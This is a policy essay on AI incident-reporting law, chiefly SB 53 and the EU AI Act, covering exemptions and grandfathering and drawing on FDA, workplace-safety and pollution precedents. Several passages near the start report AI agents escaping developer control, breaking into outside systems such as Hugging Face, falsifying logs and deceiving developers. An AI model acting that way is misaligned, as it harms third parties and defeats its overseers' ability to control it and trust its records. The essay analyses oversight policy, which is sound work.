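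OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The figure is OpenAI's own count of lost control and does not mean that its agents carried out 80 attacks. The state learned of it through an investigation that began after the summer's publicity. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages and of refusing to describe every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has cooperated and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

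Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. It rests on two general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and its title page does not cite SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, let its agents access other organisations' systems without permission, and endangered the community through unsafe testing. It asks the court to order changes, take away any profits from unlawful conduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. No court has ruled on the claims.

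A lawsuit can punish conduct that a reporting law doesn't mention, but it is a poor substitute for regular reports. It starts only after an authority suspects something, and the company has reason to disclose as little as possible while it defends itself.

### Proposed amendments

OpenAI proposed its own amendment in August. It would require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around internal security controls. Monitoring is a useful addition, because a developer can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. But as worded, the proposal does not explicitly require developers to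 tell the state what they find.

On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. He asked them how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hackings, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", came out on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the emergency office and four outside experts, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

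According to CalMatters, the report recommends widening incident reporting and cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, says companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. This would remove the condition that kept most of the 2026 intrusions outside the law.

| Event | SB 53 as enacted | SB 1047 | OpenAI's monitoring proposal | November report |
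|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face and falsify logs | Arguably reportable as deception | Probably reportable | Covered | Reportable |
| Agents hijack an outside website | Not reportable without injury, catastrophic harm or deception of the developer | Reportable if it increased the risk of critical harm | Covered only if confidential information was at risk | Reportable |
| Agents take over the developer's own systems | Reportable only if they deceived the developer and showed increased catastrophic risk | Reportable if it increased the risk of critical harm | Not covered, because no third party is involved | Reportable |

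The November report's approach is the broadest, but it depends on a definition of "loss of control", which SB 53 doesn't provide. This omission matters little while an incident must also involve death or injury to be reportable. Without that requirement, the definition would almost entirely determine which incidents companies had to report. If "loss of control" meant that an agent had acted on systems it had no permission to use, five companies with 80 incidents each would produce 400 reports, a manageable number. If it included every occasion when an agent ignored an instruction, the total could be many times higher.

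The 48-hour deadline would help less than the wider definition if it still ran from discovery. OpenAI publicly disclosed the intrusion on 21 July, so its report would have been due on 23 July instead of 5 August, but the state would have known about the intrusion either way. For the German website, any duty to report could have alerted the state months before the press found the incident, provided that OpenAI had noticed it.

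None of this is law yet. Legislators cannot introduce new bills until they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "full incident reporting" into law. Wiblin notes that an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it would need a two-thirds majority in both houses. A bill from a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended.

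## Granting exemptions without losing the data

Most of the 2026 intrusions fell outside SB 53's definitions, but a law can also lose information through its exemptions. Legislators usually have a good reason for an exemption, and that reason largely determines which information goes missing. AI reporting laws make allowances for small developers, research, open-source models, incidents already reported to another authority, and information that would be dangerous to publish.

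### Small developers

SB 53's penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), applies only to "a large frontier developer". A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue is too small to qualify, so it must report a death but could conceal it without risking a fine. In practice this is close to an exemption, and it is easy to miss because anyone who reads only the reporting duty would assume that every frontier developer reports to the state.

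Such a company still takes some legal risk. SB 53 protects its safety staff if they tell the attorney general about a violation. The attorney general might also argue that hiding an incident breaks the Unfair Competition Law, which the state is using against OpenAI.

The argument for exempting small companies is that a large fine could ruin a start-up over one mistake. Scaling fines to revenue would address that concern. The current maximum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. At the same rate, a company with $50 million in revenue would face a maximum fine of $100,000.

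The state is unlikely to learn much from voluntary reports about models below the compute line. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving these models, but it doesn't encourage companies without a frontier model to do so. According to CalMatters, only three of the 13 AI companies that a Stanford University group studied in 2025 regularly reported incidents. SB 53 also gives volunteers little in return, since it lacks the leniency that American aviation promises pilots who report their own mistakes.

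### Research and testing

The EU AI Act excludes models and systems developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (AGORA's copy of the Act). It also excludes most research and testing done before a model goes on the market or into service. *Recital 25*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies both exclusions as necessary to support innovation and respect scientific freedom (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Because of these exclusions, a university does not have to document a model that it trains for one study and then discards.

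Exemptions may also hide models that a company uses but never sells. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and a developer could keep a model in-house permanently. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers such models, but argues that it generally does, because a provider can put a system into service "for own use". It also argues that the research exemption applies only if research is the sole purpose, so a model that also helps the company's lawyers and recruiters would not qualify.

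A model used only to help build the next model is a harder case. The company could call this scientific research, but the recital distinguishes scientific from "product-oriented" research. Its second half, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that other AI systems remain covered even when people use them for research. Both points favour a narrow exemption.

Accidents during testing are more likely to fall outside the Act. Pistillo reads the Act as arguably not covering testing before internal use, but he notes that providers of models with systemic risk must manage those risks throughout development, including before release. These two points are hard to reconcile when a model headed for the market breaks out of its test environment.

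SB 53 distinguishes more clearly between routine disclosure and incident reporting. A developer that gives outsiders access to a model mainly for evaluation does not have to publish a transparency report. It still has to report critical safety incidents involving unreleased models, though these do not include a model deceiving its developer during an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior. This is a better way to protect research, because it spares testing the routine paperwork but still lets the state learn about a death.

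### Open-source release

In the EU, the provider of an open-source general-purpose model doesn't have to write technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. If the provider is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because publishing a model reveals little about the data used to train it or how the provider complied with copyright law.

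The European Commission's guidelines explain that open models help research and the economy, and that publishing them already provides much of the transparency that the documents are meant to provide. To qualify for the exemption, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and anyone must be free to use, change and share the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with very many users to get separate permission. A provider also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website, alongside paid advertisements.

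Training compute is one of the facts that can go undisclosed under this exemption. The Act requires the technical documentation to state it, but the conditions for open-source release don't. By the 6 × P × D formula, a dense model with 100 billion parameters passes 10^25 operations once it has trained on about 16.7 trillion tokens. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can count the parameters, but they can't tell from the weights whether the company used 15 trillion tokens or 18 trillion.

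The exemption lapses if the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then write the full documentation and report serious incidents. Ending the exemption where the risk grows is sensible, but the AI Office depends on the provider to declare that its model has crossed the threshold. Requiring every open-source provider above 10^23 FLOP to report its estimated training compute would let the office see which models are close to the threshold. Providers already have to make this estimate to know which duties they have.

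SB 53 has no open-source exemption. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing the weights of a frontier model requires a transparency report.

### Incidents reported elsewhere

Companies reasonably object to reporting the same incident to two authorities, so the AI Act limits what some providers of high-risk systems must report under it. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider reports only infringements of fundamental rights to the AI authority if equivalent EU rules already require it to report incidents or if the system is a medical device. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives critical infrastructure as an example, since the EU's cybersecurity law already requires incident reports in that sector.

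Sending incident reports to separate sector regulators can scatter the evidence. The European Commission's draft guidance describes incident reporting as an early warning system that should help AI authorities spot harmful patterns. If the same model contributed to a wrong diagnosis in one country and a power cut in another, each report could go to a different sector's regulator, on a form that might have no field for the model involved. National AI authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, but they can only report the ones they know about.

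California's provision for accepting equivalent federal reporting keeps the reporting duty strong but doesn't guarantee the state access to the reports. A developer that chooses the federal route must tell the emergency office, and breaking the federal rule then counts as breaking SB 53. The office must withdraw its acceptance if the federal rule no longer qualifies. But AGORA's text of SB 53 states explicitly that the federal rule doesn't have to require developers to send reports to California. The office's yearly summary covers only incidents it has reviewed, so the published total could fall simply because companies switched to federal reporting.

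A narrower American exemption avoids this loss. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let the foreign manufacturer and the importer of a medical device agree that only one of them will report an event, according to Hogan Lovells' *Medical Device Alert* (2019). The FDA still gets one complete report. California could get the same result by asking developers for a copy of whatever they send to the federal government.

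### Confidential reports

SB 53 shields incident reports, summaries of internal risk and employees' reports from public-records requests. The legislature found that they might all contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a strong reason for confidentiality when a report describes a flaw the developer has not yet fixed. A company may also write more frankly if it knows its competitors won't read the report.

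People outside government learn the least. The emergency office may send reports to legislators, the governor and other agencies, but the public gets only an anonymised yearly summary. CalMatters points out that the summary won't show which models were involved, so a hospital choosing between two models would learn nothing from it about either. A summary detailed enough to be useful might also identify the company.

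SB 53 handles redactions in published documents better. A developer that removes sensitive passages must describe what it removed and why, where it can do so safely, and must keep the full version for five years. The law has no similar rule for incident reports and sets no date after which they become public. Publishing each report a set time after the developer fixes the flaw would protect security without keeping the report secret permanently.

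### The FDA's summary reports

Medical device regulation provides a long record of what happens when a regulator receives reports that the public can't see. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which normally publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. From 1997 to 2019, the agency's Alternative Summary Reporting programme excused some manufacturers from filing many of these reports individually.

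The FDA granted these exemptions because about 15 reviewers were receiving thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who helped create the programme, described reading them one by one as "mind-numbing". Exempt manufacturers instead sent a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, which reviewers could check for new problems or sudden increases.

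The FDA granted 108 exemptions, each for well-known events associated with a particular device, according to Shuren's *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, issued when he headed the agency's device centre. Manufacturers still had to report deaths individually, except for some sudden deaths among patients who had received certain heart valves at least five years earlier. The agency sometimes revoked an exemption when a company kept putting ineligible events in its spreadsheets. This was a defensible way to manage reviewers' time.

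But doctors did not know that the public database was incomplete. After a surgical stapler locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the non-public file received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports.

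KFF Health News, then called Kaiser Health News, published these figures in March 2019. It found that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the non-public file since 2016. A former head of the FDA said he had never heard of the programme. The list of exempt devices was public at first, according to Kessler, but by 2019 the agency declined to release a complete one.

The FDA had already begun winding the programme down. In 2017 it revoked most of the exemptions and made the remaining companies file a public "companion" report stating the number of events in each spreadsheet. It still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports through the programme in the first nine months of 2018, according to RAPS's *FDA to End Alternative Summary Reporting*.

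KFF Health News later reported that the FDA's commissioner at first had no immediate plans to release the old reports. On 2 May the agency announced on its website that it was ending the programme, and in June it revoked the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions and published the data. *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Brennan, 2019) dates the release to 21 June.

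The FDA's *MDR Data Files* put the total at over six million records for 1999 to 2019. KFF Health News reports 5.7 million injuries and malfunctions. The FDA warns that some records only update earlier ones, which may explain part of the difference. Breast implants accounted for more than 350,000 apparent injuries filed through summary reporting, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*.

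The replacement, Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting, covers more than 5,600 types of device. Companies can use it without applying, but only for malfunctions, not for deaths or serious injuries. Their quarterly summaries go into MAUDE, and the FDA can demand individual reports if it sees a public health problem. The program keeps most of the saving in reviewers' time while letting doctors see that a device has been failing.

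Other exemptions were still in effect when the journalists investigated. One let a manufacturer file a single public report for many injuries alleged in lawsuits, and one report on pelvic mesh covered 1,175 patients. Another, for events recorded in medical societies' registries, allowed a single filing to cover as many as 347 deaths, bypassing the rule that deaths need individual reports.

The FDA had received stapler reports through the programme for nearly 20 years, but it began a review of stapler safety only after the article appeared. In 2021 it reclassified the devices to increase oversight. Outside readers seem to have prompted a review that the agency's own access to the data had not. The released records can't show how many injuries earlier publication would have prevented. Reports of this kind don't establish how often a device fails, since many failures go unreported and the FDA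 doesn't know how often doctors use each device.

Ending an exemption can also mislead people. Medtronic, a leading manufacturer, publicly reported about 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after losing its exemption. Someone who didn't know about the change could have concluded that the staples had become 11 times as dangerous.

### Small and low-hazard workplaces

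The FDA at least had the data, whereas American workplace-safety rules allow some employers not to record injuries at all. Companies that had ten or fewer workers throughout the previous year don't have to keep routine injury records, and neither do workplaces in listed low-hazard industries. An industry generally qualifies for the list if its rate of more serious injuries is no more than three-quarters of the national average. These rules spare millions of shops and offices from keeping a log that would usually be empty.

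Two requirements limit how much data is lost through exemptions. Exempt employers must still report a death within 8 hours and a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. They must also keep full records for a year if the government asks them to in writing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of them to do this for its annual injury survey, so it can still estimate injury rates in exempt businesses, and the government can use those rates to revise the list of low-hazard industries.

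The survey does not sample farms with fewer than 11 employees, and it also leaves out self-employed farmers and their families. J. Paul Leigh and colleagues estimated in 2014 that American farms had about 143,000 injuries and illnesses in 2011 and that the survey missed 78 percent of them, with a range of 62 to 88 percent under other plausible assumptions. The small-farm exclusion explains only part of that gap, which also reflects the exclusion of farming families and errors in counting workers. The estimate also assumes that small farms are as dangerous as large ones, which the survey can't test because it has no data from small farms.

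An AI authority could sample exempt developers in the same way. Suppose 40 companies were exempt and the authority asked 10 of them, chosen at random, to report for a year. If those 10 reported six incidents, it could estimate about 24 for the whole group. This would be better than no estimate, but it would be rough, because with so few companies a single careless developer could account for most of the incidents.

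### Design tests

These cases suggest five things to check before granting an exemption. The table applies them to the FDA's old and new programmes, the rules for small workplaces and the main AI exemptions.

| Exemption | Must someone keep the records? | Does a summary remain? | When does it end? | Can outsiders see who uses it? | Does a serious event override it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA summary reports before 2017 | Yes, and the FDA received them | Yes, but not in public | When the FDA revoked it | No | For deaths, with an exception |
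| FDA malfunction summaries | Yes | Yes, in public | When the FDA requires individual reports | Yes | For deaths and serious injuries |
| Small US workplaces, except farms | Only on request | Yes, through a sample survey | When the company grows | Not easily | For deaths and some severe injuries |
| EU research exemption | No | No | On release or other use | No | No |
| EU open-source exemption | Not the technical documentation | The published model and information about it | When the model has systemic risk | Yes, from the licence | No |
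| SB 53, federal route | Depends on the federal rule | None for the state | When the federal rule no longer qualifies | Not necessarily | Depends on the federal rule |
| SB 53, confidential reports | The state holds the reports | An anonymised yearly summary | Never | The rule is public, but not who has reported | No |

Record-keeping matters most, because a later government can't recreate missing records. The FDA published 20 years of hidden reports within months of deciding to, but no one can recover data on injuries that small farms never wrote down. The override for serious events is the next most important, since an authority may need to act on a death before any yearly summary arrives. It should apply to every exemption in the law, or companies may be able to avoid it, as device makers did by using the registry exemption.

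An expiry date is useful because the reason for an exemption can disappear. The FDA granted reporting exemptions for risks that were supposedly well known, but surgeons may not know about a failure that is familiar to the regulator, and the failure can become more common or more harmful. An AI authority might excuse developers from reporting a common type of failure in agents, then find a year later that agents with more access were causing much greater damage. If the exemption expired after two years, the authority would have to look at the evidence before renewing it.

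An exemption's five conditions could be light for a small AI developer, although regulators can fairly object that an exemption with so many conditions may not save much work. The developer could keep a private log of incidents and file one short form a year giving the number of each type. The authority would publish a list of exempt companies or models and require a full report only after a serious event. A university that trains small models for research could have a lighter version, with a log only for models that can act outside the laboratory's own computers.

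## Bringing existing models under a new duty

Grandfathering depends on a model's release date, whereas exemptions usually depend on who the developer is or what it does. A model released the day before a law takes effect can therefore have lighter duties than an identical one released the day after. Nearly every model in daily use when a reporting law takes effect was released earlier, so the legislature's treatment of existing models strongly affects what the authority learns in its first years.

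### Four ways to treat what already exists

A legislature can apply a new duty to new and existing models at the same time, or give existing models a later deadline. It can also wait until the owner changes an existing model, as when a city requires an old building to meet the current fire code only after a major renovation. A fourth option is to exempt existing models permanently. AI law uses the first three approaches, sometimes within one statute.

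| Transition rule | Example in AI law | When it reaches an old model or system that nobody changes |
|---|---|---|
| Full application at once | SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| Fixed later date | EU duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2027 |
| Application on change | SB 53's transparency report; EU rules for most high-risk systems in private use | Never |
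| Permanent exemption | None in these laws | Never, and a change makes no difference |

Full application can also cover systems that are several years old. A separate California law on training data, summarised on CalMatters' page about SB 53, applies to generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022, four years before that law's first deadline.

### The EU's dates after the Omnibus

Providers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirms. The Digital Omnibus did not change this deadline, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that it deferred none of the duties for general-purpose models.

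Whether a model counts as existing depends on when it reached the market, not when training began. A company still training a model with systemic risk on 2 August 2025 was expected to notify the Commission within two weeks.

The later deadline also covers updates. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model, so the 2027 date applies to updated versions too. A company could release a model in July 2025, make it far more capable with reinforcement learning in 2026, and still have until August 2027 to comply. A competitor that reached the same capability in 2026 with a new pre-training run would have to comply on release. This looks too generous, since developers now get much of their progress from training after the pre-training run, although the advantage lasts two years at most.

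Article 111 of the Act treats high-risk systems differently, covering those already on the market only if their design changes significantly after a cut-off date. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus replaced the original cut-off of 2 August 2026 with the date the high-risk rules start, which is 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. The delay therefore postponed the duties and added 16 or 24 months' worth of new systems to the group that may never be subject to them.

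The number of exempt systems can keep growing after the cut-off. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system by then can keep selling units of the same type and model without new duties, as long as the design stays the same. A company that sold a single AI safety component for lifts on 1 August 2028 could still sell identical ones in 2035 without new duties. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the Omnibus doesn't define which changes would end this protection, so providers can't be sure.

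Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. The Act sets no such deadline for banks or private employers. Its outright bans, such as the one on social scoring, apply to old systems too.

### Did the Omnibus delay incident reporting?

The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents, is in a different chapter, and the amended text sets no new date for it. On a literal reading, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026.

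But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections. Until they apply, no system is legally high-risk, so providers have nothing to report under Article 73. While the deal was still provisional, Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties that legislators planned to delay. Under either reading, the first reports are due in December 2027 at the earliest.

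Article 111 causes the larger loss of reporting because it exempts old high-risk systems from the whole Act, including the duty to report serious incidents under Article 73, unless their design changes significantly. Suppose an employer installs a recruitment system in November 2027, and in 2032 someone discovers that it has been rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity. If the design has not changed significantly, the provider doesn't have to report this under the AI Act. The good reasons for not making a provider redesign a finished product don't justify exempting it from reporting serious harm.

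### Old models under the state laws

SB 53 has no general clause for existing models, so whether a duty covers them depends on the wording of that duty. In all three states, a model released before the law took effect needs no transparency report until its developer changes it substantially. The Illinois law doesn't define "substantial", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

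The incident duty covers old models. In AGORA's text of SB 53, frontier developers include anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, and they must report critical safety incidents involving any of their frontier models. Large developers' risk frameworks must also apply to all their frontier models, regardless of age.

SB 53 is less clear about old incidents. It gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, and doesn't state that the incident must have happened after 1 January 2026. If a developer discovered in February 2026 that it had lost control of a model the previous November and someone had been hurt, the wording would seem to require a report. The developer could argue that courts usually presume new laws don't apply to past events.

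Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, which gave companies three months to release models without having to publish a transparency report. The public probably lost little, because the leading developers already published long "system cards" about new models, which count as transparency reports under SB 53.

### Three models from 2025 to 2028

Suppose a large company releases three models in the EU and the United States in March 2025, each trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The company runs Model A on its own servers and never changes it. It also runs Model B itself and substantially modifies it in June 2026. It publishes the weights of Model C, which people are still downloading in 2028.

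| Date | Model A, unchanged | Model B, updated in 2026 | Model C, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | California's incident duty begins | The same | The same |
| June 2026 | Nothing new | Transparency report in California; EU deadline does not move | Nothing new |
| 1 January 2027 | Incident duties begin in New York and Illinois | The same; no report there for the 2026 update | The same as Model A |
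| 2 August 2027 | All EU duties for models with systemic risk | The same, covering the 2026 changes | The same; the open-source exemption does not apply above 10^25 |
| During 2028 | Still no transparency report in any state | A new report in all three states after any further substantial change | Duties continue, but the company cannot withdraw existing copies |

Suppose that on 1 November 2026, before the EU's duty applies to these models, an agent running on each of the three escapes control and seriously injures someone. The company must report all three accidents to California within 15 days of discovering them. It doesn't have to report any of them to the AI Office, not even the one involving Model B, which it had retrained five months earlier. If it had first released the models in 2026, it would have had to report all three to the AI Office as well.

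If another company builds Model C into a recruitment system and first sells that system in 2028, the system is new even though the model is old, so its provider will have the full high-risk duties, including incident reporting. A company that started selling the same product in November 2027 will not have those duties.

### Reliance, retrofit cost and delay

The usual case for grandfathering is that people invested in good faith under the old rules and that changing a finished product costs more than designing a new one to comply. In *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006), the economist Robert Stavins acknowledged the appeal of both arguments and added a political one. Owners of existing plants are easy to identify and can lobby, while many of the people who will build future plants don't yet know that they will build them.

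But Stavins also explained how lighter rules for old equipment can defeat the purpose of the law. Suppose replacing an old machine would save its owner $10 million a year, and a new rule costs $12 million a year for each machine it covers. If the rule covers only new machines, the owner would lose $2 million a year by replacing the old one, and so keeps it. If the rule covers both, the owner pays the $12 million either way and replaces the machine to save the $10 million. When new machines are much cleaner than old ones, a rule for new machines alone can slow replacement so much that pollution ends up higher than with no rule.

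Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist, questioned the reliance argument in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). Investors normally bear the risk that a competitor or a fall in demand will ruin their investment, and this makes them careful. Kaplow saw no general reason to protect them from changes in the law. An investor who expects protection will keep building things that a new law is likely to restrict.

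Steven Shavell argues in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008) that when someone has already paid to comply with an old rule, the improvement from a new rule may not be worth paying to comply again. In that case, it is better overall to exempt what already exists from the new rule, even if the owner could have seen the change coming.

These arguments lead to different results for different AI duties. Shavell's argument applies most clearly to retraining, which can cost as much as building the model. The Commission accepts this and doesn't require providers to retrain old models or make them unlearn data where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome.

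Documentation costs less, but some old training records may no longer exist. The Commission lets providers leave gaps if they disclose and justify them. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes that these providers have until August 2027 to publish the required summary of training data. A later deadline seems reasonable for documentation.

Neither reliance nor retrofit cost is a good reason to delay incident reporting. The developer doesn't have to change the model or reconstruct its history, only report incidents that happen after the duty begins. The AI Act had also been law for a year when its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so a company that released a model that June already knew about them.

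### Power plants and routine maintenance

American air-pollution law is the standard cautionary example of grandfathering. In 1970, Congress provided for federal emission standards for new power plants, and in 1977 it added a permit process, New Source Review. Existing plants were exempt from both until their owners modified them, although states could still limit their emissions. The statute defined a modification as any physical or operational change that increased emissions, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) excluded routine maintenance, repair and replacement.

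Owners therefore had a reason to keep old plants running and to describe the necessary work as routine. Wisconsin Electric planned to replace major parts of its Port Washington plant, whose five coal-fired units dated from 1935 to 1950, so that it could run until 2010. The company argued that this work was routine, but the EPA disagreed, and in 1990 a federal appeals court sided with the agency on that point.

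In 1999 the government began suing other utilities over projects that some of them had finished years before. American Electric Power, one of the utilities sued, settled in 2007 and agreed to spend an estimated $4.6 billion on pollution controls at 16 plants. In 2003 the EPA had tried to end such disputes with a rule that generally treated replacing equipment as routine if it cost no more than 20 percent of the value of the whole unit. A court struck the rule down in 2006 because the law Congress wrote covered "any physical change".

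The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that in 2010 generating units that had started up in or before 1978 produced 45 percent of the electricity from fossil fuels but 75 percent of the sulphur dioxide. Per megawatt-hour, they emitted about 3.6 times as much sulphur dioxide as newer units.

Grandfathering explains only part of this difference. Coal supplied 93 percent of the older units' electricity but only 36 percent of the newer units'. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue tried to isolate the effect of the rules in *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993). They estimated that stricter treatment of new plants had raised the average age of utilities' equipment by about three years, but found no significant effect on total sulphur dioxide emissions. There is therefore stronger evidence that grandfathering kept old plants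 running than that it increased pollution.

Jonathan Nash and Richard Revesz examined this history in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (2007). Their main concern was how long the relief lasted. Exempting a plant that would soon close does little harm, but the exemption had no end date and gave owners a reason to keep their plants open.

In 1990 Congress capped the total sulphur dioxide from power plants, old and new. Owners of old plants then had to cut emissions or buy allowances, whether or not their repairs counted as routine. Emissions fell from nearly 16 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010, though cheap low-sulphur coal and later rules contributed.

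### The chemicals inventory

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 shows how grandfathering can leave a regulator with less information about existing products than about new ones. Companies had to notify the EPA before they made a new chemical. Chemicals already in use went onto an inventory, which began with about 62,000 entries, and companies could keep making them without a similar review.

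Before the EPA could require tests of an existing chemical, it generally had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and many people might be exposed. Showing a risk is difficult without test data. In 2005 the GAO reported that the agency had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals. A 1998 EPA review of nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in large amounts found a full set of basic toxicity data for only 7 percent and none for 43 percent.

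A 2016 reform made it easier for the EPA to order tests and required it to evaluate existing chemicals in order of priority. Companies also had to report which chemicals they had made, imported or processed in the previous ten years. The EPA classed the rest of its inventory as "inactive", and anyone who wanted to bring one of those chemicals back had to notify the agency first. By early 2019, after four decades, the inventory had grown to 86,228 chemicals, of which 40,655, less than half, were active.

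The list took less time than the rest of the reform. The EPA issued its first ban under the new evaluation process in March 2024, nearly eight years after the reform. The ban covered the type of asbestos still imported into the United States.

The EU set fixed deadlines for the same problem. Its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, required companies to stop selling existing chemicals unless they registered them by 2010, 2013 or 2018. The first deadline covered the largest-volume chemicals and some of the most dangerous ones. By the last deadline, companies had registered about 21,500 substances. Many of the files were incomplete, but companies had to supply the data even if the regulator had not yet shown that a substance was dangerous.

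### How far this carries over to AI

Exempting existing models from a reporting duty gives companies much less reason to keep them running than exempting old plants from pollution controls does. American Electric Power's settlement came to almost $290 million per plant. A transparency report takes some staff time, and no company would keep an outdated model for years to avoid writing one. The EU's duties to evaluate and reduce systemic risk are more expensive, but competition still pushes developers to replace their models.

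Commercial models also have short lives. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. Customer complaints can delay a model's retirement. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained so much that it restored the model for subscribers within days, but retired it from ChatGPT about six months later. By comparison, Port Washington's oldest unit was 55 years old when the court ruled on its repairs.

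Quick retirement limits the harm from an unreported model, but it also makes a distant fixed deadline less useful. If a company released a model in early 2025 and retired it at the end of 2026, the model would be gone before the EU's 2027 deadline. The AI Office might never receive a report on it, even if it had hundreds of millions of users, so the two-year delay would work like a permanent exemption. A deadline of three or six months would suit commercial models better, at least for incident reports and a short description.

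High-risk systems are more like power plants, in that a bank or a factory may use the same software for ten years or more. Article 111 gives it a reason not to replace or improve that software. A provider might put off a useful safety improvement because it could count as a significant design change. The EU could weaken this incentive by setting an end date for private systems' exemption, like the one for public authorities, and by applying Article 73 to all of them now.

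Published weights are more like chemicals, because many companies can use the same model long after its developer has lost interest in it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, is above the EU's upper compute threshold by the estimate given earlier, so Meta must meet the duties for a model with systemic risk by August 2027. Some of these duties make little sense for this model, because Meta can't protect weights from theft after publishing them and won't see most of the incidents that other people's copies cause. Companies that run old open models for many customers would see more of these incidents, but the rules for general-purpose models put the duty to report on the provider.

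The inventory reset suggests an easy first step. On the day a law takes effect, each developer could file a list of the models it still offers or has published, with each model's release date, estimated training compute and approximate number of users or downloads. It could update the list once a year and mark retired models. The authority would then know which old models people still use and could ask for fuller reports on those first, as the EU did with high-volume chemicals. None of the three states requires such a list, although New York and Illinois could ask large developers for one in the disclosure statement.

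## Measuring a modified model against the original

Developers build many of their new models from existing ones, as DeepSeek did with R1, and many companies adapt open-weight models for their own customers. A reporting law therefore has to specify a baseline and how much a model must change from it to count as a new reportable model. It also has to specify whether the company that modified the model is responsible only for the compute it used or also for the compute used to train the original.

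A reporting rule that counted every change to a model could impose a frontier developer's duties on a hospital that fine-tuned a chatbot on its own forms. Ignoring all changes could let a company make an old model far more capable without having to report anything.

### The EU's one-third rule

Under the AI Act, a company can modify a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how much change this takes. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

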